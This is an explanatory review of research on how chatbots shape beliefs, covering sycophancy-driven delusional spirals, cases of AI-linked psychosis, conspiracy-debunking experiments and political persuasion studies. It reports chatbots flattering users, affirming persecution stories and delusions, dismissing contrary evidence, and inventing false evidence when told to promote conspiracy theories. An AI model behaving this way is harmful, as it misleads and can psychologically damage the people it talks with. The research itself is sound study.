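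Next, the researchers made the user suspect that the bot might be flattering her. She didn't know how often it flattered, so she started by treating every value of π as equally likely and updated her estimate from the bot's replies. With a bot that could invent evidence, this made spirals much rarer. At high levels of sycophancy, she soon noticed that the bot always took her side, stopped trusting it and stayed near 50%. Bots that flattered less often were harder to detect, and when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

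Combining the two safeguards did not eliminate spirals. When the bot told only the truth and the user suspected flattery, spirals were rarer than for an unsuspecting user, but their rate exceeded the impartial baseline once π reached 0.2. The truthful bot misled the suspicious user more often than the lying one did. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical signs of flattery than invented claims. According to UNU, they compare this to a judge who knows that a prosecutor is presenting only favourable evidence but convicts more often because of it.

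A user who suspects a chatbot of flattering her can still be misled, but the risk is limited if she has an accurate idea of how it chooses its replies. If she starts out 50% sure of each answer, Bayes' theorem implies that her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong one is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The same limit applies to honest sources, which can also mislead her through a run of true but unrepresentative evidence. It doesn't hold if she mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source.

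In the simulations, sycophancy makes spirals more frequent, but a wary user facing an extremely sycophantic chatbot usually ends up undecided. This contradicts UNU's description of the work as a mathematical proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", whatever the user's initial scepticism. The simulated rates also can't serve as estimates for real people. Chandra and colleagues make a fair point about scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

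### People drawn into delusions

Some real cases resemble these spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. One person began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters, and another died by suicide.

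In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and they sometimes dismissed evidence against a belief. They also followed the user's lead. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported such spirals, and the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of these spirals.

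These logs can't show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users, who may have received just as much flattery. It's hard to separate cause from effect, because people who are already deluded may draw more affirmation from the AI. There were too many messages to read by hand, so the researchers had a language model label them, and its labels agreed only moderately with their own.

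The psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin, whose review is quoted in BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, thinks that chatbots may amplify delusions in vulnerable people, but says that experts are split on whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that a chatbot had told her "You're not crazy". But she was bereaved and had been going without sleep, so the case doesn't settle the question.

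Medical records give a better idea of how often psychosis is linked to chatbot use. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for terms such as "ChatGPT" and found 28 patients with psychosis linked to using a chatbot. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), that is about 1 in 7,700 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely set off new ones. About 61% of the patients were in their first psychotic episode.

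The true number is probably higher, because a search of this kind misses people who never sought treatment and patients whose clinicians didn't record their AI use. Still, the figure fits the experience of John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, who said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients but it never came.

Many more people might become mistaken in ways less extreme than psychosis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In some of those, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". The researchers mostly measured the potential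 for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to believe. They also looked at each conversation separately, but a spiral can run through hundreds, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower than the share of conversations.

### What could break the loop

The loop depends on people taking a chatbot's approval as evidence, and many may discount it. If the man with the stock market pattern thinks the chatbot is only 1.2 times as likely to approve when he is right, three affirmations raise his confidence from 60% to 72% instead of 92%. This slows the loop but doesn't stop it, because ten affirmations would still raise his confidence to 90%. To stop it, he would have to ignore the approval altogether or treat repeated approval as a single opinion.

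In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot did not end up significantly more certain than people with a neutral one. This result is hard to reconcile with a feedback loop that strengthens beliefs with every message, at least for ordinary users discussing personal matters.

It also matters whether the man hears from anyone else. Suppose that after the three affirmations, a friend who knows statistics gives him two independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the pattern is a coincidence as if it is real. His confidence falls from 92% to 75% and then to 43%, so he now thinks the pattern is more likely a coincidence. But the flattery still has a large effect, because without the chatbot the same evidence would have taken him from 60% to about 9%.

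*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends the work of Chandra and colleagues with a mathematical model in which a user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. In the model, genuine outside information can move a user out of the delusional state. A real person has to come across that information, such as a friend's objection, and believe it, and he may ask the chatbot what it thinks. Some of the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs explained away contrary evidence.

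Finally, most chatbots supply facts as well as approval. A single fact that is eight times as likely if the pattern is a coincidence as if it is real would cancel all three affirmations. Luettgau and colleagues detected no loss of learning when GPT-4o took the user's side, which suggests that people can still learn facts from a chatbot that agrees with them. But whether those facts correct a mistaken belief depends on which ones the chatbot supplies. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, the sequences were genuine examples of the rule, but most people using the default assistant still missed the rule because they seldom saw a sequence that contradicted their guess.

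## The view that existing opinions and trusted sources usually win

Both views so far depend on people giving a chatbot's answers a good deal of weight. Some political scientists and psychologists doubt that they do. Politicians, advertisers and religious leaders have always tried to change people's minds, but have mostly failed with people who already had opinions and trusted sources. On this view, AI advice will matter mainly where people have neither.

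The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the general case in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). People who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit, so he expects humans to have some protection against exploitation. The experiments he reviews suggest that people check a claim against what they already believe and trust its source according to how competent and well-meaning it seems. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, he thinks people are, if anything, too hard to influence. The caution that protects people from lies can also lead them to reject a correct answer when it contradicts a false belief.

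### Receiving a message and accepting it

The American political scientist John Zaller set out an influential account of political persuasion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and must then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. But they are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values or comes from the other side, so they reject more of what they receive. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore

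P(change) = P(receives it) × P(accepts it, once received)

These invented figures show what follows for a message that conflicts with people's values:

| Attention to politics | Receives it | Accepts it, once received | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Some | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Close | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The middle group changes most, because it hears a fair amount and resists only some of it. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer has received the message, so the first column rises to nearly 100% for everyone. The chances of change become 80% for the least attentive group, 50% for the middle group and 10% for the most attentive. If Zaller is right, chatbots should have the most influence on people who pay little attention to politics, and almost no more influence than the news on people who follow politics closely. But people can resist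 a message only if they notice that it conflicts with their views, and a chatbot's answer has no party label to help them notice.

Zaller also thought that most people don't have a single fixed opinion on each issue. When surveyed, they answer based on whatever considerations are on their mind. A message can therefore change someone's answer for a while by making one consideration more prominent, without giving them a lasting new opinion.

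### Campaigns that persuade almost nobody

Election campaigns offer the best evidence for the sceptical view. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements from American campaigns. In the two months before a general election, these had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people supported. The researchers' best guess was that campaign contact persuades 1 voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was 1 in 175.

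Most voters may throw the leaflets away and never receive the message. To test this, Kalla and Broockman ran nine more studies with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. They compared voters who heard the political message on their doorstep with voters who heard an unrelated one, so they knew that the first group had received it. Adding these studies to the earlier ones on personal contact gave an average effect of 0.58 percentage points near a general election, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

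The same canvassers did persuade people in other circumstances. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, they gained about 6 points in late summer. When the researchers surveyed the same Ohio voters again near election day, that effect had disappeared, and canvassing at that stage had no detectable effect. Campaigns also moved votes on ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a policy, by about 3 points on average.

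Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by the other information voters have. Close to a general election, voters have heard the main arguments from the media, and most can choose a candidate by party. In a primary, all the candidates belong to one party, so voters can't use party to choose between them. This fits the idea that persuasion works where people lack other guidance, although primaries also differ from general elections in other ways. The studies measured choice of candidate, and opinions on a single policy may be easier to change.

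### How much weight people give to advice

Someone who consults a chatbot has asked for its opinion, which makes it more like an adviser than a campaign. Psychologists study advice by having people make an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. They then calculate how far each person moved towards the advice, a measure that Schultze (2015) describes as the percentage weight the person gave it:

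weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses that an orange has 100 calories, an adviser says 60, and he settles on 88. His estimate moved 12 of the 40 calories toward the adviser's, so he gave the advice a weight of 30%. A weight of 0% would mean he ignored the advice, and 100% would mean he adopted it.

People in these experiments typically give advice a weight of about 20% to 40%. If the adviser is as well informed as the person asking, averaging their two opinions would usually give a more accurate answer, so people give advice too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. They also found that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. A common explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but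 not for the adviser's. If so, they should give more weight to a chatbot that explains its answer than to the bare numbers offered as advice in many of these experiments.

Burn-Murdoch's formula for his simulated users amounts to a weight of advice of 20%. That is within the usual range, but a single figure for everyone is hard to defend. In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. A fixed 20% would therefore tend to exaggerate how far well-informed people with extreme views will move. The difficulty of the question also matters. In an experiment described in *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, people guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph relied on advice more when the picture was blurred.

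Few people care how many calories an orange has, so these experiments can't show how much weight people give to advice about abortion. A weight of 30% is also large compared with the effect of any campaign. The research better supports the claim that knowledge reduces the influence of advice than the claim that advice has little influence.

### Beliefs that serve a purpose

Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, thinks some beliefs resist evidence, however good. He describes two kinds in Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025). A functional belief ties a person to a family, a religion or a party, so the person loses something by giving it up, even if it is false. An ontological belief, as he uses the term, is the idea that a matter is subjective or unknowable. Someone who thinks the climate is too complex for scientists to study can accept every figure a chatbot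 gives her and still dismiss the conclusion. In Bayesian terms, she gives all the evidence a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone with a functional belief may see that the odds have changed but have good reasons not to act on the change.

The idea is hard to test because researchers would need to measure what a belief does for someone before trying to change it. Calling a belief functional only after it has resisted evidence explains nothing. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed false or unsupported beliefs with GPT-4o. Participants became less certain of most of these beliefs, but Republicans did not become less certain of theirs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Those beliefs could be functional, but certainty did fall for the belief that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election,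 which is at least as closely tied to party. Thomas Costello, a psychologist who has tested chatbots on conspiracy theories, told Nautilus that believers can revise their views if the evidence is compelling enough.

### Are fears about AI misinformation overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, two communication researchers, and Mercier applied the sceptical view to the common fear that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. They argued that supply had never limited how much misinformation people consume. The internet already contains far more of it than people read, and a small group of very active users who seek it out account for most of its consumption. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand matters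 more than supply.

They also argued that making misinformation more convincing would not change much, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news for the overall effect to favor misinformation. AI also makes personalized messages cheaper to write, but it doesn't reduce the cost of getting them to people.

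Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. A larger gap is that they wrote about false material that other people produce and spread. A woman who asks a chatbot about vaccines is already paying attention to it, so reaching her is no longer a difficulty. The researchers mentioned chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, but set the possibility aside as speculative.

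After the 2024 elections, two of them returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025). They argue that AI affected those elections much less than commentators had predicted, and less than politicians' willingness to lie. This time they also consider people who use chatbots for information or form relationships with them. They accept that conversations with language models can significantly change opinions, including on conspiracy theories and vaccination. But the researchers who found this paid their participants. Outside an experiment, Simon and Altay expect people to avoid or distrust a chatbot that contradicts them, much as many conspiracy theorists distrust Wikipedia. They cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and only 7% used it that way, though these figures may now be well out of date.

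Simon still held this view after later experiments found that chatbots could be highly persuasive. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, published in Transformer, he argues that deeply held political beliefs are still hard to change and that AI's effect on elections will probably remain limited.

### What the sceptics should expect to see

If the sceptics are right, AI will have little effect on which party people support or on their religion. People often form these opinions early, share them with family and friends, and have trusted sources to consult about them. None of the campaign or advice experiments above tested religious belief, so the prediction about religion rests on theory. If a conversation does change a political opinion, the effect should fade as the person hears from other sources, as it did in Ohio.

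Effects should be larger on unfamiliar questions, such as a rule change at a regional water board, because a person with no opinion has nothing to weigh against the chatbot's answer. The weight-of-advice formula can't be applied in that case, since it requires a first estimate. Simon and Altay also accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in data voids, where little reliable material exists, though they see no reason why it should do better there than content written by people.

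AI should also have less effect when a trusted source contradicts it. In a later paper on advice, Yaniv (2012) notes that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. Suppose the total is 30%, and is the same for one opinion as for two. A woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a supplement works, and a chatbot puts it at 20%. Her estimate falls to 62%. If her doctor also says 80%, and she trusts the two equally, the chatbot's opinion gets only 15% of the weight and her estimate falls to 71%, which is half the drop.

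Trusted sources can also change minds quickly when they agree. Simon and Altay point out that when Queen Elizabeth II died, people accepted it at once because they trusted the journalists who reported it. Simon and Altay expect a chatbot's persuasiveness to depend partly on whether it seems to agree with sources people already trust.

### Leaflets and long conversations

The main argument against the sceptical view is that it relies on studies of leaflets, advertisements and short visits. A chatbot can answer every objection a person raises, with facts chosen for that person, for as long as they want to talk. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, in experiments in four countries, chatbots in many cases moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more.

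Some of the older messages were also tailored to individual voters, which weakens this objection. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them, and then explained the candidates' records on it. The timing of the surveys may matter as much as the length of the conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in one of the chatbot experiments, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. Canvassers in Ohio had an effect of similar size before it faded, although the comparison is rough because the scales differ. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which chatbots were about as persuasive as traditional campaign methods. The chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100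 for traditional methods, but campaigns would find them harder to use on a large scale.

One difficulty for campaigns is getting voters to talk to their chatbots at all, which the researcher David Rand calls a high bar in an article on AIhub. This is much easier for a default assistant that people already use for work or recipes, because they can ask it about a candidate whenever they like. The sceptics' point that attention is scarce doesn't apply to these users, although their point that people resist persuasion still might. But people who choose to ask about a candidate may also be the ones who haven't yet made up their minds.

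## Whether AI can talk people out of false beliefs they hold firmly

Psychologists often treat belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret plots of powerful people, as a prime example of resistance to evidence. The usual explanation is that these beliefs meet a need, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group, so facts do little to change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed instead that believers have different reasons, which a standard fact-check can't all address. They argued that a language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

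### The original experiments

Costello and colleagues tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50. They then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes, and rated the statement again. For the treatment group, the researchers gave the model the participant's reasons and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The comparison group talked to the model about a neutral topic.

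In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the comparison group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. After the first experiment's conversations, 27.4% of the treatment group were below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The researchers surveyed these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign of the fading that sceptics would expect. Even if everyone who skipped the later surveys had returned to their old belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points.

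The effect was smaller for the beliefs that mattered most to people. Among participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, it was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The conversations probably weakened these beliefs, but by less than half as much as the average.

### What made the conversations work

To find out why the method works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 believers, and these were the main versions:

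| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the chatbot argues against the theory, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| The chatbot has instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The chatbot's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warn people that the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
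| The chatbot has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the standard one. It told stories, drew analogies and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It was as warm as the standard chatbot, while the version told only to inform was much less warm but about as effective as the standard one. Rapport is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the method works. People are also unlikely to have lowered their ratings just to please the researchers, because those who talked to the chatbot without facts could also tell what was expected of them.

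The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning at once, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most. It could also reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so tone or length may still make a small difference. The warning had no detectable effect in this experiment, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent cut persuasion by 6.7 points.

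A second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. It fell by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's reasons, so most of the effect didn't depend on back-and-forth.

Costello and colleagues also looked at people who said that most of those close to them agreed with the theory. Their belief in it fell 7.3 points more than the comparison group's. The chatbot should have failed with them if these were functional beliefs in Oktar's sense, which people keep because they would lose too much by giving them up. But the experiment didn't measure what they would lose, and a person can doubt a theory without telling anyone.

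Most believers still believed the theory afterwards. In the second experiment, the average belief rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a full conversation. By the odds rule, a person who makes that change has treated the conversation as evidence about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. That is far too little weight when the theory is, for example, that the moon landing was faked. But in the first experiment, about 45% of the participants who explained their reaction had not lowered their rating at all, so the others must have lowered theirs by much more than the average suggests.

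### Theories about events a few days old

A model can rebut moon landing conspiracy theories by drawing on evidence that people have collected over decades. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on recent events, when much less evidence was available. They ran one experiment with 472 people within days of the shooting that injured Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views of the event. Some talked to a Google Gemini model that tried to change their minds, some debated cats versus dogs with it, and some read a list of 15 facts about the shooting.

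Compared with a conversation about cats and dogs, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. These effects were about half the size of those in the 2024 experiments. When the public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot Trump, the model relied less on facts and more on the argument that it is wise to wait for them. Costello and colleagues suggest that this worked because the beliefs were new and not yet firmly held.

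The conversation also did better than the list of facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list achieved very little. By contrast, the single message in *Just the Facts* had most of the effect of a full conversation. Facts may persuade mainly when they answer the reasons a person has given, although neither study directly compared a tailored message with a general one. A model's facts can also be out of date. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

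The researchers then tested whether the conversations had made people warier of later conspiracy theories, with mixed results. Two months after the first shooting, a second gunman hid on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey about it, those who had been given the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment surveyed more believers (872) about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan, and found that the debunking conversation had made no detectable difference (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). The conversation appeared to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but after the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the drop was 2.3 points and no longer significant. Since both follow-ups measured other beliefs, they can't show whether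 people still doubted the original theories.

### How people resisted

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own reanalysis of the 2024 transcripts, led by Brown. They found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory. Some thought the chatbot was gullible, and one complained that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Others didn't trust the official sources it relied on, or argued that liberals program all chatbots. One person was sick of talking to "a pile of wires" and told it to go away.

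*Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that even people with low trust in AI lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a comparison group. However, someone who expects a chatbot to repeat the official account whether or not it is true will treat its answers as no evidence either way, and more facts from the same source won't change that.

Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations may have reinforced the beliefs of people who resisted. The quotations they cite show anger and frustration, not stronger belief, and Nyhan's work suggests that corrections rarely backfire. They also object that researchers can't treat these conversations as a single treatment, because one paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words and no two conversations were alike. The chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on open questions,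 affirmation and reflective listening, without being told to. This manner probably wasn't what persuaded people, because in the later experiments a chatbot that kept the warmth but left out the facts had little effect.

### A null result on the 2020 election

One attempt to apply the method to a single, highly partisan theory failed. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025) is a master's thesis from the University of Maryland. Conway recruited people who had supported Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the result. Fifteen of them discussed the election with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and ten discussed the best genre of music. The fifteen were on average 81.7% sure of their belief before the conversation and 81.9% sure afterwards, and none of them abandoned it.

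Conway attributes this to attitude strength. Belief in election fraud combines certainty, moral conviction and party identity, each of which makes a belief harder to change, whereas many of the theories in the 2024 study had no strong tie to a party. This explanation is plausible, but the thesis didn't test it. Its questionnaires measured certainty but not moral conviction or party identity. The music group hardly changed their minds either, even though taste in music has little to do with morality or party. Conway attributes this to their near-total certainty.

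Fifteen people are also too few to settle the matter. Their individual changes included a fall of 40 points and a rise of 20, and the 95% interval for the average change is about −8 to +8. The 2024 experiments included enough believers in 2020 election fraud to estimate the effect on them separately, and the estimated fall was 10.6 points, with an interval from 5.5 to 15.7. Both results are compatible with a fall of about 7 points. If people's responses vary as much as they did in *Just the Facts*, a trial with 15 people would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a real fall of 10.6 points.

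The chatbot itself may have been the main problem. Conway designed it to encourage reflection without confronting people, and several participants complained that it gave them no evidence. One wrote, "AI only asked me questions". In this respect it resembled the chatbot without facts in *Just the Facts*, which did little to reduce belief in any kind of theory. Party identity may well weaken the method, but the thesis is poor evidence that it makes the method ineffective.

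### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

If facts are what persuade people, invented facts might persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told a model to argue either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. These were the average changes in belief, in points:

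| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the researchers asked the AI to be truthful. In both experiments without that request, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it, and people rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting the theory. The researchers allowed the three newer models to invent evidence, and between 41% and 89% of the factual claims these models made when promoting a theory were false. Debunking did produce more of the very large changes in belief. With the first model in the table, 16%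 of people moved at least 40 points against their theory, while 7% moved that far in favour.

The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds, partly because the model often failed to argue for the theory and sometimes ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded people by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, much like the truthful but selective bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

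The damage was reversible, at least within the hour. When the researchers revealed that the first model had misled people, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Debunking conversations also reduced the share of people willing to post publicly in favour of their theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than 9.

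All these people started out unsure, so we can't tell from the results how much a chatbot could strengthen a belief that someone already holds. But the results do show that the method's success with false beliefs can't be explained by people recognising the truth when they hear it. That success depends heavily on what the model's maker or operator has told it to argue, and on whether the model will refuse to lie.

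### From a paid study to ordinary life

People in these studies signed up for an online survey without knowing that it was about conspiracy theories, and most stayed when they found out. Simon and Altay's main objection is that they were also paid. Even so, 32 people quit the debunking conversation in the Trump experiment, compared with 3 in the group discussing cats and dogs and none in the group reading the facts. The debunking group was about twice the size of each of the others. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged, so the reported effects already account for them, but they can't account for believers who would never have started the conversation.

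The absence of believers who wouldn't choose to argue with a chatbot could matter more than anything else in these experiments. If only 5% of believers put their theory to a chatbot that argues back, and their belief fell by 14 points, the average fall across all believers would be 0.7 points. Costello and colleagues accept that getting people to talk to an AI about conspiracies is "a substantial challenge".

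Because the single message worked, a believer who asks one question might get most of the benefit from the first reply, which makes the challenge somewhat smaller. But people in the experiment had already written out their theory and their reasons for believing it. Someone who just asks a chatbot for the best evidence that 9/11 was an inside job hasn't given it any reasons to rebut, and may get only that evidence.

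Brady and Finkel object that researchers designed these chatbots to challenge people, which is only partly right. The chatbot told to inform did as well as the one told to persuade, but it was also instructed to supply counterarguments. It is less clear whether a default assistant would supply them unprompted. GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories even when told to promote them, which suggests that it would, but Batista and Griffiths found that the default GPT-5.1 mostly showed people examples that fitted their guesses. Well-known theories are probably easier for a model to counter, because its training text contains many rebuttals of them but none of a theory that someone has worked out alone about their employer or neighbours.

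## Whether AI can move political opinions and votes

Two large studies published in December 2025, in *Science* and *Nature*, found that chatbots can move people's opinions on policies and candidates. Changing political opinions is a harder test for a chatbot than debunking a conspiracy theory, where the facts usually support its argument. Facts rarely settle a political question, and most people already know which party they trust.

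### A test on 707 political issues

In the *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults discuss politics with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reported 76,977 participants, but a published correction changed this to 76,977 responses because some people had taken part more than once.

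The average version of the chatbot moved opinion 9.4 points towards its side, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with it. These chatbots therefore mainly countered existing opinions, partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. But the ratings didn't measure how firmly people held their opinions. The 707 statements ranged from immigration to public sector pay, and GPT-4o wrote many of them, so some participants may never have considered the question before.

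Talking to the AI persuaded people more than reading its arguments. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it 2.9 points more than that. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points more. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which is close to what Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories.

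The researchers also varied the AI itself, to find out what makes it persuasive:

| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
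| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after their initial training. This difference affected persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points estimated for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of this later training, so nobody outside the company can say which part of it made one version more persuasive.

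The second model in the table had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. When Hackenburg and colleagues applied this method to a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help.

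### Tailoring the argument to the person

Tailoring arguments to each participant made little difference in these experiments, although many people have worried that AI will persuade voters this way. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party, but no method added more than a point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had similarly found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages that drew on data about the reader and messages that didn't.

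The result seems to conflict with the finding that believers in a conspiracy theory respond to a message that answers their own reasons. This may be because a chatbot learns a person's reasons during the conversation, so it gains little from having them in advance. Knowing someone's age and party is also different from knowing why they oppose a policy.

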